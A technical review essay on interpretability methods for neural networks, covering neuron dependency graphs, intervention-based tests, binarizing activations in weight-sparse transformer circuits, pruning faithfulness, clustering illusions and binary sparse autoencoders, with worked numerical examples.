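Hu and Tian (2022), in *Neuron Dependency Graphs*, looked for logical relations between neurons. Each node in their graphs is either the on/off state of a neuron or the class that the network predicts. Each arrow is an approximate implication, such as "when neuron A is on, neuron B is on". For example, they trained a network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Its graph has an arrow from neuron 28 to neuron 31, because neuron 31 is usually on when neuron 28 is. Another arrow shows that neuron 26 is usually off when the network predicts "even".

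Hu and Tian extracted the implications from training data and report high accuracy when they checked them on test data. They found this for transformers and convolutional networks (a type common in image recognition), and on images, ordinary language and program code.

Depending on how it is scored, an implication can have high accuracy even when the two neurons are unrelated. Suppose that, out of 10,000 test inputs, neuron A is on for 200 and an unrelated neuron B is on for 5,000. B will then be on for about 100 of A's 200 inputs. Only the other 100 contradict "A implies B", so the implication holds on 99% of all inputs. Counting only the inputs where A is on reduces the score to 50%, but even this stricter score would reach 95% if B were on for 95% of inputs. *N2G* (2023), which predicts when a language model's neurons fire, faces the same problem. A neuron stays off on far more tokens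 (words or pieces of words) than it fires on, and always predicting that it won't fire is almost perfect on those tokens, so *N2G* scores firing and non-firing separately. The equivalent precaution for implications is to compare how often B is on when A is on with how often B is on overall.

Approximate implications also don't chain reliably. Suppose A is on for 40 inputs, B is on for those 40 and 960 others, and C is on for 950 of B's 1,000 inputs. Then "A implies B" is always right and "B implies C" is right 95% of the time. But the 50 exceptions may include all 40 of A's inputs, in which case C is never on when A is. A reader who follows the two arrows through the graph would wrongly predict that C is usually on when A is.

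Hu and Tian found implications that held up on new data only in trained networks, so correlations in the data are not enough to produce them. Trained networks also had implications when the inputs were random, which suggests that the implications come from the learned weights. However, training can change how often neurons fire, and with it the accuracy that unrelated neurons would reach by chance, so the comparison with untrained networks doesn't fully rule out chance as an explanation. Hu and Tian also found implications between two layers of one network, and between neurons in two independently trained networks.

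### From implication to cause

Two separately trained networks are not connected, so overwriting a neuron in one cannot affect the other. If a neuron in the first network implies a neuron in the second, the reason must be something the networks share, most obviously the input. For example, a picture of a 4 may turn on a neuron in each. Hu and Tian's control therefore shows that an implication can generalise to new data without any causal influence between the neurons.

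The same thing can happen inside one network. Let two neurons in the first layer compute

A = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
B = ReLU(x1 + x2)

Whenever A is on, x1 + x2 is above 1, so B is on too. This holds for every possible input, but setting A to 0 or to 100 leaves B unchanged, because B depends only on x1 and x2. Likewise, no neuron in a feedforward network can affect another in the same layer, because each layer computes its activations only from earlier layers. An implication between neurons in different layers can also hold without one affecting the other. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes C = ReLU(B − 0.5). Whenever A is on, B is above 1, so C is on too, even though C has no connection to A.

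Listing every causal connection would not help much either. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on individual neurons reveals a link to all downstream neurons, which merely reproduces the network's architecture. For an on/off description, it is more useful to know whether turning neuron A on moves neuron B across its threshold, but we can't infer this from Hu and Tian's implications.

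An arrow from A to B also doesn't necessarily mean that A causes B. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) gives the example "If I were in Berlin, I would be in Germany", which is true even though being in Berlin doesn't cause Berlin to be in Germany. It cites the philosopher David Lewis, for whom an event E depends causally on C only if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. An implication from A to B doesn't establish the second condition, because it leaves open what happens to B when A is off. The arrow from "even" to "neuron 26 is off" also runs against the order of computation, since overwriting the prediction cannot switch off an earlier neuron. Its contrapositive, "if neuron 26 is on, the network doesn't predict even", could be a causal claim, but testing it requires an experiment.

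Hu and Tian intervened on neurons to change a network's prediction. To make the network predict the digit 2, they started from neurons that are sufficient for that class, meaning that the network predicts 2 when they are on. They then looked for neurons that are necessary for these, meaning that they are on whenever the sufficient ones are, and activated them. Hu and Tian report that this changes the classification to the chosen class. The implications alone don't guarantee this result, because the necessary neurons may also be on for many other digits. The result is therefore causal evidence that these groups of neurons can drive the output.

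However, this intervention's result is not evidence for the arrows between neurons, because the intervention turns on N directly. To test the arrow from A to N, a researcher would turn on A alone and see whether N turns on too. The intervention could give the same result if the neurons did not influence each other and each only added to the score for "2". The result may also depend on how strongly the researcher activates each neuron.

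*Neuron Dependency Graphs* nevertheless describes the graph as a causal abstraction that "unfolds" in the same way as the network under interventions, and bases this on the theory of Geiger and colleagues. Their 2021 paper also gives a way to measure partial success. The method tests one variable of the simpler model at a time, using only inputs that the network classifies correctly. It swaps activations between all pairs of these inputs and looks for the largest set within which every swap has the predicted effect. On that set, the simpler model counts as an abstraction of the network. For the language model BERT, Geiger and colleagues found sets of significant size for almost all the variables they tested. A comparable test of a dependency graph would intervene on each neuron and check every state that the graph predicts would follow, not just the final class.

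### Graphs built from interventions

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) divides a network into groups of neurons and builds a graph of how they depend on each other by lesioning, or disabling, two groups at once. To test whether group Y still matters once group X is gone, it lesions both and measures the loss in accuracy. It then lesions X together with each of 50 random sets of neurons, all the same size as Y and from the same layer. Y counts as important only if losing it reduces accuracy more than losing any of the random sets. If Y matters in the intact network but not once X is gone, Y's contribution probably depended on X.

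A lesion that sets ReLU units to zero puts them in their natural off state, so it doesn't require choosing an "on" value. But the lesion doesn't show what turning the units on would do.

Later work has moved further towards measuring influence. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2024) builds its graphs from interventions on paths through the network, because correlation-based methods pick up spurious associations. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) connects neurons in image models using one score for sensitivity and another for similarity of meaning. *NeurFlow* (2025) searches image classifiers for a small set of core neurons whose deactivation significantly alters a concept, then studies how groups of these neurons interact.

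*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) also uses thresholds. It starts from neurons responsible for a class and finds the neurons in the preceding layer that contribute most to them, measured by the average of weight times activation. It then picks the best threshold for each of these neurons and uses it to turn the neuron's activation into a true-or-false statement. Weight times activation is exactly what a neuron adds to the later neuron's sum, and rescaling the earlier neuron doesn't change it. Each selected pair therefore has a real connection, unlike A and C in the example above. This doesn't establish that all activations above the threshold have the same effect.

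### The same explanations tested in two ways

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested claims about neurons by observation and by intervention. Bills and colleagues had made the claims by using GPT-4 to write short explanations, such as "days of the week", for 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL.

For the observational test, Huang and colleagues read each explanation as an on/off claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on all texts that mention the concept and on no others. They sampled 300 explanations from the top-scoring 0.6% in the original evaluation. Only 64% of the test examples that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the examples that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. The F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.56 out of 1. Randomly paired explanations and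 neurons scored zero.

The original evaluation missed these errors because of the texts it used. For each neuron, it compared GPT-4's predictions with the real activations on ten texts, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Random texts rarely contain "2001", so the mistake would hardly ever show up. Huang and colleagues caught such mistakes by writing sentences that covered everything an explanation described.

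For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues used tasks that depend on the concept and that the model performs perfectly. Given "The year after 2023 is", for example, the model should answer 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran these tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which cover 80,000 of the explanations. They ranked neurons by how well the explanation fitted and swapped the activations of between 1% and 100% of them at a time.

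GPT-4's explanations predicted neuron activations clearly better than chance, but on most tasks the neurons they picked out had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Numbers were the exception, with an effect somewhat above random. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour as expected.

However, a neuron can fail the intervention test even if the on/off explanation of it is correct. A neuron that is simply on for every year is on in both prompts, so swapping its activation can't turn 2024 into 2001. The swap can only work if the activation carries information about which year it is, and "this neuron fires on years" doesn't imply that. The failure is strong evidence that these neurons don't store the year by themselves, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference whether they are on or off.

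Huang and colleagues also ranked neurons by how consistently they were active on the concept and inactive on other words in the test inputs. This ranking was also observational, but it did far better than GPT-4's explanations. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So part of the problem was that the explanations described the activations badly. Careful observation can narrow down the neurons worth testing, although the groups here still contained hundreds of them.

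Huang and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit of analysis, but more recent work is more favourable to neurons, at least in groups. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues find that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. They use neurons to trace circuits, the parts of a model involved in a particular task.

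### Sufficient neurons found by experiment

Hu and Tian identified sufficient neurons from data, whereas Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, found them by intervention. They looked for a small set of conditions, each fixing one neuron at one value, under which the language model Gemma-2-2B kept its original output when they edited the prompt. The set's precision is the share of edited prompts on which the output stayed the same.

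The search begins with Circuit Tracer, a tool that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output. It replaces parts of the model with more interpretable components trained to approximate them, so the "neurons" are not necessarily the model's original units. Yu and colleagues run Circuit Tracer on edited versions of a prompt, record each neuron's highest activation, and multiply it by 6.5. They then go through the neurons from largest to smallest contribution and keep each one that raises precision when fixed at this value. They stop once precision reaches 90%, then remove any unnecessary neurons from the set.

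| Task | Method | Neurons fixed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | WASD | 1.53 on average | 91.9% |
| Sentiment of sentences | Circuit Tracer, top 3 | 3 | 46.4% |
| Completing factual statements | WASD | 2.82 on average | 92.6% |
| Completing factual statements | Circuit Tracer, top 3 | 3 | 48.0% |

The 92% is less informative than it looks because the search continues until precision reaches 90%. The small number of neurons is more interesting. Yu and colleagues also amplified the neurons in the comparison, using factors tuned for the purpose, so amplification alone doesn't explain the gap. But WASD selects neurons using the same measure the table uses to compare the methods, while Circuit Tracer selects them by estimated contribution. Yu and colleagues also don't report how often the output stays the same when they edit the prompt without fixing any neurons.

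A second experiment shows that the neurons' causal effect carries over to new prompts. Yu and colleagues used a handful of Chinese prompts to identify neurons that keep the output in Chinese, then held those neurons fixed while the model completed English prompts. The completions were in Chinese 89.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% when they steered the model through the prompt and 14.8% when they used neurons from Circuit Tracer.

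Still, neither experiment shows that the neurons have an "on" state in the sense of a discrete abstraction. Each condition fixes a neuron at one value, 6.5 times the highest activation recorded on the prompt and its variants. A neuron may force an output at that value but have little effect at its usual activation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that too large a factor can exaggerate one neuron's importance and hide the interactions that normally produce the output. Scaling down the measured effect wouldn't give the effect at usual activations either, because a neuron's effect isn't generally proportional to its activation. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) intervened on individual neurons in language models and found substantial non-linear effects that differed from neuron to neuron. Testing whether "on" is a single state would require fixing the same neurons at several of the values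 they normally take and comparing the outputs.

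## Replacing activations with discrete values in a running network

Yu and colleagues fixed a few neurons at values far above their usual range. A substitution test usually covers many more units. It replaces each unit's activation with a value from its usual range that represents its discrete state, so that the next layer receives only the state, and measures how much the output changes. The test is mainly for networks trained with continuous activations. Other models are trained to be discrete from the start, such as binary sparse coders and codebook models, whose layers can only pass on vectors from a fixed list.

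### Running the test

After choosing thresholds or clusters, the researcher picks a value to represent each state. The obvious choice is the mean activation in that state. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on half of the inputs that turn it on and 3 on the other half. Replacing both with 2 preserves the unit's average contribution to the next layer, but the activation is off by 1 on each of these inputs. This error is harmless if it is too small to push later units across their cutoffs. The researcher can also search for the values that give the lowest loss. This gives the discrete description the best chance of matching the network's performance, but the values may then compensate for errors elsewhere.

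An experimenter can replace activations in one place or everywhere at once. When all of them are replaced, errors can add up, and an early replacement can push a later unit across its threshold. Errors can also cancel, so replacing everything is not always the harder test. For example, let y = 1 when h1 + h2 exceeds 3, and suppose that each input either turns both units on or leaves both at 0. The inputs that turn them on come in two equally common kinds, A and B, and the mean "on" activation of each unit is 1.75.

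| Input | h1 | h2 | Original sum | Sum with only h1 replaced | Sum with both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 3.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.5 |

Replacing both units leaves every output unchanged. Replacing only h1 looks like a milder test, but it reveals the problem by changing y to 0 on inputs of kind B, where a high h1 was compensating for a low h2.

The last choice is how to measure the change. For language models, researchers usually measure the loss. The loss for one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, so it is 0 when p is 1 and about 0.69 when p is 0.5. An average loss can hide rare failures. If a feature is on for 1% of inputs and the substitution adds 2 to the loss on half of those inputs, the average rises by only 0.01. Accuracy can hide more, since two networks can both be right on 88% of images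 but on different ones. Counting how often the original and altered networks give the same answer avoids that problem.

### Step functions in weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports a substitution test that covers every node of a circuit at once. OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero, so each neuron has few connections and its role is easier to trace. They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quote to close a string.

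For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit they could find that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, channels inside the attention layers, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer adds to and passes on. Pruning freezes every node outside the circuit at its mean activation over the training data. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same loss on the training data.

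To binarize a circuit, the researchers put a step function at each of its nodes:

ψ(x) = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and ψ(x) = r otherwise

The function has two parameters, the low value ℓ and the high value r, and the threshold always lies halfway between them. To find starting values for a node, the procedure tries thresholds at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way between the node's lowest and highest observed activations. For each threshold, it sets ℓ to the mean of the activations below the threshold and r to the mean of those above. It then keeps the pair that harms performance least.

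The threshold can move in the process. Suppose a node's activations run from 0 to 8, the best candidate threshold is 2, and the mean activation is 0.5 below it and 6.5 above it. The step then falls at 3.5, halfway between the means, so an activation of 3, which was included in the high mean, is replaced with 0.5.

Training introduces the step function gradually. A parameter t falls from 1, where a node passes on its activation unchanged, to 0, where the step is complete. It follows the formula (1 − progress)⁵, so halfway through training t is already about 0.03. The circuit therefore runs almost normally for a short period, followed by a long one in which training can adapt it to nearly discrete values. The result measures how well a binary version of the circuit can work after some tuning, which is a more lenient test than simply rounding the activations.

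Even so, the average loss over the tasks rose from 0.15 to between roughly 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model. The probability of the right token correspondingly fell from 86% to between 78% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers write that they could often binarize a task, which is compatible with these averages. If 16 tasks stayed at 0.15 and the other four rose to 0.65, close to guessing, the average would be 0.25. But an average of 0.5 can't come from a few bad tasks unless the model does worse than guessing on them.

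The results were noisy, but models tended to be easier to binarize if they were larger with the same number of non-zero weights, or had more non-zero weights at the same total size. The models with more non-zero weights also had larger circuits. Weight sparsity thus seems to make circuits smaller without making their activations more binary. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that a unit with few connections has to carry more information in each activation value.

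The nodes that were hard to replace with two values include the three-valued bracket counter and components whose values grow over the course of a text, especially attention key channels. An attention head takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, and the weights depend on how well a query at the current token matches a key at each earlier one. With only two values, a growing key can only divide the text into an early part and a late part, and it gives every token within a part the same preference.

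The number of states a node needs also depends on the inputs. In the circuit that closes strings, one node is positive inside double-quoted strings and negative inside single-quoted ones. Two states are enough for this task because every prompt ends inside a string. On Python code in general, the node also takes values close to zero, outside strings, so a two-valued step function would have to assign ordinary code the same state as one kind of string. The researchers picked this node as an unusually clean example. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* examines single weights over the whole training distribution to study the wider problem that a component can have different functions on different inputs.

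### A channel that measures nesting depth

The bracket-counting circuit in one of these models depends on the magnitude of an activation. The model must close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. An opening-bracket token activates a detector. A head in layer 2 gives almost the same weight to every token so far, so it averages the detector's activation over the text, and it writes this average to channel 1249 of the residual stream. A head in layer 4 acts as a threshold, responding only when channel 1249 is high enough, and its response makes the model predict two closing brackets.

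The circuit averages rather than counts, so its answer depends on the length of the text. The example below uses invented numbers and a cutoff of 0.15 for the second head.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one | one |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two | two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one | two |
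| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two | one |

The trained model made both kinds of error. An unmatched bracket in a code comment led it to close a flat list with two brackets, and long nested lists led it to predict only one, even before pruning. Its failures on long lists tracked the activation of channel 1249. The researchers designed the attacks from a circuit they had already worked out, so the errors are good evidence for their account. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they average too, although the failures could have another cause.

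Channel 1249 might still pass a binary substitution test on this task, because the head that reads it has a single soft cutoff, and values on the same side of the cutoff have nearly the same effect unless they are close to it. The natural label for the high state is "nested", but a reader who uses it will expect two brackets on a long nested list, where the channel is low. The substitution test can't detect this error because the code assigns the state from the activation, without using the label. On the long list, it replaces a low activation with the low value, and the original and altered networks give the same wrong answer.

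The compact version of the circuit also omits layer 3's contribution to channel 1249, which apparently amplifies the signal from layer 2. To check that this contribution was redundant, the researchers replaced it with a linear function of layer 2's contribution. The loss on the training data rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set layer 3's contribution to zero. They therefore removed it from the circuit and scaled up the layer 2 signal. This was also a substitution test, but it kept the magnitude and simplified only its source.

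### Low loss with a different mechanism

The step functions apply to the pruned circuit, so they are weak evidence about the full model if pruning has changed how the network performs the task. Pruning is itself a crude substitution, because it gives every discarded node a single state with a single value. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, confirms that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but gives several reasons to doubt that these circuits match what the original model does.

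The replication used simple English sentences instead of Python. In one task, the model reads a sentence containing a name and has to continue with "he" or "she". The replication also tested a nonsensical version, in which the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was correct more than 95% of the time, compared with about ten nodes for the sensible version at a similar loss. There is no reason to expect the full model to contain a mechanism for the nonsensical task, but with thousands of nodes to keep or discard, pruning could assemble one from nodes that do other things.

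Pruning also changed what individual nodes represented. In the pruned circuit, one node was negative on questions and near zero elsewhere, and the circuit used it to tell questions from statements. In the original model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Binarizing this node in the circuit would therefore give two distinct states that the full model doesn't have.

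Circuits found by pruning can fail on new kinds of input. In prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with the pronoun for the first name. If the two names always differ in gender, a model can take the shortcut of choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name. The largest model got 89% of prompts right when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it was not relying on the shortcut. The replication pruned this model 100 times, using only prompts with names of different genders. The loss fell below 0.15 in 77 runs, but many of the resulting circuits almost never gave the right answer when both names had the same gender.

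These results do not carry over directly to the OpenAI circuits. The replication mostly set discarded nodes to zero instead of their means because this gave smaller circuits, though the post acknowledges that means might have been more faithful. Its criticism is also limited to the pruning method and does not cover weight-sparse training. But the more a procedure can adjust, the weaker a low loss is as evidence about the original network. This problem applies to step functions too, since their two values per node also come from a search for low loss.

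### A network whose output layer reads only signs

In some networks binarizing a layer costs nothing, and the architecture guarantees it. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, trained image classifiers with a last hidden layer of 256 units and gave each unit two states, positive or not. In their fully binary network, the output layer first takes the sign of each activation and then adds up the signs with binary weights. The score of class k is

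score(k) = Σ w(k, j) · sign(h(j))

where h(j) is the activation of unit j and w(k, j) is its weight for that class. Replacing every activation with its sign changes nothing, because the sign of a sign is the same sign. Activations of 0.1 and 10 are interchangeable whatever the other units do, so for this layer and its output the binary description is causally exact. Flipping a unit's state has a predictable effect too, since it shifts the score of each class by a fixed amount.

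The measurements agree, as they must. Chan and colleagues ran the output layer on the original activations, on their signs, and on signs that a set of rules had predicted from the image:

| Dataset | Accuracy with original activations | With signs | With signs predicted from pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.98% | 98.98% | 84.68% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 87.83% | 87.83% | 78.41% |
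| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 96.93% | 96.93% | 58.80% |

We can't infer anything about networks that use magnitudes from the equality of the first two columns. Chan and colleagues trained a second network with binary weights but ordinary ReLU activations between its hidden layers. Running this experiment on that network would have been more informative, but they did not do so.

The last column instead shows how well simple rules predict whether each unit is on. For each of the 256 units, Chan and colleagues trained a Tsetlin machine, a method that learns rules of the form "this pixel is bright and that one is not" and combines them by vote. Fidelity is the share of test images on which the vote matches the unit's actual state, averaged over the units.

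| Dataset | Accuracy, binary weights only | Fidelity | Accuracy, fully binary | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.65% | 85.99% | 98.98% | 84.31% |
| KMNIST | 98.86% | 74.63% | 96.93% | 73.71% |
| FashionMNIST | 94.20% | 83.92% | 87.83% | 85.10% |
| SVHN (street numbers) | 95.01% | 67.77% | 73.10% | 73.12% |
| CIFAR10 (objects) | 91.06% | 71.54% | 65.39% | 70.99% |

Always guessing a unit's more common state would be right 61% to 74% of the time, depending on the dataset. Most of the rules do better than that, but for the fully binary network on SVHN their accuracy is close to this baseline.

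The two tables show that a network can classify an image correctly even when many of its units are in the wrong state. A fidelity of 84.31% on MNIST means that the rules set about 40 of the 256 units incorrectly per image on average. The output layer still produced the right digit for almost 85% of the images, because it adds up many units and some of the errors cancel or don't matter. On KMNIST, about 67 units were wrong, and accuracy fell by 38 percentage points. Judging the rules only by the classifications on MNIST would overestimate how well they describe the layer.

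In a separate comparison on SVHN, the rules reached 87.52% fidelity when each colour value of a pixel became a single bit, split at its median, but only 83.02% with four bits. More bits provide more information, but training then has more conditions to search in the same time. Chan and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Two of their one-bit encodings are identical by definition and still differed by 0.33 percentage points on SVHN, so small differences mean little.

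### Clusters that fit familiar inputs

A discrete description can also match a network closely on familiar inputs but fail on new ones that the network handles well. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. The model had to predict the type of a closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. It seems to compute the nesting depth in the first layer and use it in the second to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket.

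The trained models were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing was familiar from training, and nearly perfect on unfamiliar patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in training they were right about 75% of the time. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer in three ways:

- Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group, so that it has finitely many states.
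- Dimensionality reduction keeps the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most. The numbers stay continuous, but there are fewer of them.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the best-matching token, where the original spreads some of it over others.

They fitted the first two on 1,000 training strings. Both matched the model well on familiar patterns but less well on unfamiliar patterns and deeper nesting. For example, a simplified model with only four of the 32 dimensions gave the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still nearly perfect. Someone who studied the simplified model would have concluded that the network could not generalise this far.

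The errors suggest why. When a simplified model attended to the wrong token, that token was usually an even number of positions away from the right one. The keys and queries strongly encode whether a depth is odd or even, and the simplifications kept this information but blurred the difference between, say, depths 3 and 5. The coarse information was mostly enough on familiar patterns.

Clustering preserves large differences between activations, which are not necessarily the differences that later units depend on. For example, if four equally common activations are 0, 0.2, 10 and 10.2, two clusters with centres at 0.1 and 10.1 preserve 99.96% of the variance. But a later unit with a cutoff at 10.1 can no longer distinguish 10 from 10.2. If inputs that produce activations near that cutoff are rare in the test data, this error will barely affect the loss.

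One-hot attention had the opposite error. It matched the original network on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. The network sometimes fails on deeply nested strings because it gives too much attention to other tokens, even though the right one gets the most. One-hot attention puts all attention on that token, so it predicts success where the network fails. The choice of training data did not cause this error, because one-hot attention is not fitted to data.

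Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they used only dimensionality reduction to simplify larger models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and the simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for an attention head that helps copy words from earlier in the file. Reducing its keys and queries to 16 dimensions left the model's predictions for repeated words unchanged in 75% of cases in Java and in as few as 61% in the other languages.

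Some changes of input led to no gap. More deeply nested Java code made no visible difference, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket. In SCAN, a task in which models translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands, Friedman and colleagues tested combinations with the verb "jump", which had appeared only by itself in training. Neither clustering nor dimensionality reduction produced a gap. Earlier work had found that models which generalise well represent "jump" much like other verbs, so the new inputs probably fell into existing clusters. On SCAN sequences longer than those in training, both methods showed a small but consistent gap.

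These comparisons simplified one part of a model at a time. Friedman and colleagues think the gaps might be larger if someone simplified a whole circuit. Fitting the clusters on a wider range of inputs could shrink the gaps, but a feature that matters only in rare cases may still vary too little for a clustering method to keep it.

### What a small loss increase establishes

When the loss barely rises, the discrete states contain enough information to produce the output on the tested inputs, at least with the chosen values. That may be enough for someone who wants a simpler network to run or study. It is also evidence that the network does not rely on uninterpretable detail in its exact activation magnitudes for that task.

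A large increase is harder to interpret. The threshold may be in the wrong place, two states may be too few, or many small errors may have built up across the layers. A failed test is therefore evidence against only the states and values tested, and the researcher has to try others before concluding that the unit is continuous.

Neither result shows what happens when someone changes a unit's state. During a substitution test, the input still determines each unit's state, apart from errors caused by earlier replacements. The test therefore can't separate the effects of two units that are always on together, whereas overwriting only one of them would.

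As in the two-unit network, the test also does not show whether activations in the same state are interchangeable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* takes this condition from causal scrubbing, a stricter method for testing explanations. Based on its step-function results, the paper reports that its circuits meet the condition on some tasks but not reliably. But a step function inserts only two tuned values, so even a perfect score would not show that the original activations are interchangeable. In the example with h1 and h2, replacing both units with their means never changes the output, but drawing each unit's value at random from its own "on" activations gives the wrong output a quarter of the time, when both values are 1.

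## Sparse coders with binary features

In the substitution tests, researchers kept a network's existing units and looked for two values that could replace each unit's original values. With a sparse coder, such as a sparse autoencoder, they also learn the variables, and they can require every feature to be 0 or 1 from the start. Training a sparse coder leaves the network under study unchanged, whereas a codebook model has a discrete layer built into the network itself.

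### How a TopK coder works

A TopK sparse autoencoder first multiplies a layer's activations x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per feature, its pre-activation. It then keeps the k largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. Finally, it multiplies each remaining number by a vector that belongs to that feature and adds up the results, plus a second bias:

x̂ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

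Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make x̂ as close as possible to x. Suppose a coder has four features, k is 2, and the pre-activations are 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. The output is then 3.0d1 + 1.2d2 + b_dec, where d1 and d2 are the vectors of the first two features.

A transcoder uses the same formula, but it learns to predict the output of one of the network's components from that component's input, so it can replace the component. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found transcoders' features significantly more interpretable than those of sparse autoencoders. It also proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a linear function of the input, W_skip x, to the output. Quirke and colleagues use skip transcoders for most of their experiments because the extra term improves the approximation without making the features harder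 to interpret.

### From strengths to switches

A continuous feature's strongest activations can mislead people about what it represents. In the top seven tenths of its activation range, one feature in the language model SmolLM2-135M fires inside documentation strings in Python code, but below that it fires in many contexts unrelated to code. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would call it a code feature, but the decoder also uses the weak activations.

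Some researchers discard the strengths of an ordinary sparse autoencoder after training. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) records only whether a feature is active, on the grounds that nobody understands the magnitudes well. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares binarized activations with human concept labels, and deliberately penalizes features whose strength encodes several concepts. In both cases, the autoencoder itself still relies on strengths to reconstruct the activations. Quirke and colleagues removed them during training, by adding a step that turns every positive number into 1:

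x̂ = W_dec Binarise[TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)] + b_dec

In the example with four features, the output becomes d1 + d2 + b_dec. Pre-activations of 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and −2 would give the same output, so the decoder can't use the difference between 3.0 and 1.1.

The new step causes a problem for gradient descent, which changes each weight according to how a small change would affect the error. A small change in a pre-activation usually doesn't change the 0 or 1 that the step outputs, so the gradient is zero. A straight-through estimator uses the hard step to compute the output but the slope of a smooth curve to compute the gradient. The curve here is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose slope is 0.25 at z = 0 and about 0.007 at z = 5, so pre-activations near zero get the largest corrections. Quirke and colleagues found training more stable with a sigmoid temperature of 2.

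A feature in a TopK coder with binary features has two states but no fixed threshold. If k is 2 and the pre-activations are 3.0, 1.2, 1.5 and −0.5, the second feature is off, but it would be on with the same pre-activation if the third were below 1.2. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out that in a TopK autoencoder new active features necessarily push others out. "Off" can therefore mean that a concept is absent or that k other features were stronger. With 32 of 10,000 features active, the coder has over 10^92 possible joint states.

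Quirke and colleagues also tried a variant called GroupMax, which divides the features into k groups and keeps only the largest feature in each, so each group works like one variable with many states. They trained it with Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation to choosing one option from several. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) also includes a Gumbel autoencoder in its comparison of methods for producing binary codes, but it studies them for energy efficiency rather than interpretability.

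The skip connection also passes continuous values to the output, bypassing the binary features. A binary skip transcoder therefore describes in discrete terms only the part of the output that the linear term doesn't account for.

### Binary coders in SmolLM2

Quirke and colleagues trained binary and continuous coders on SmolLM2-135M at several values of k, with three random starting points for each setup. They used 10 billion tokens for most coders and 20 billion for those in the loss comparison. They also trained one binary and one continuous skip transcoder on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, with k = 32.

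As their main test of performance, they replaced the language model's activations with each coder's approximation and measured the rise in next-token loss. Binary coders raised the loss more than continuous ones and explained less of the variance in the activations. Some information in the feature strengths therefore helps the model predict text, whether or not people can interpret it.

The readability evaluation used Llama 3.1 to write an explanation for each of 400 features, 100 from each of four layers. Llama 3.1 based each explanation on 40 text passages that activated the feature, drawn from all tenths of its activation range. It then used the explanation to classify 50 activating passages and 50 random ones. In the detection test, it predicted whether the feature was active anywhere in a passage, and in the fuzzing test, whether the feature was active on a highlighted token. The score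 is again F1.

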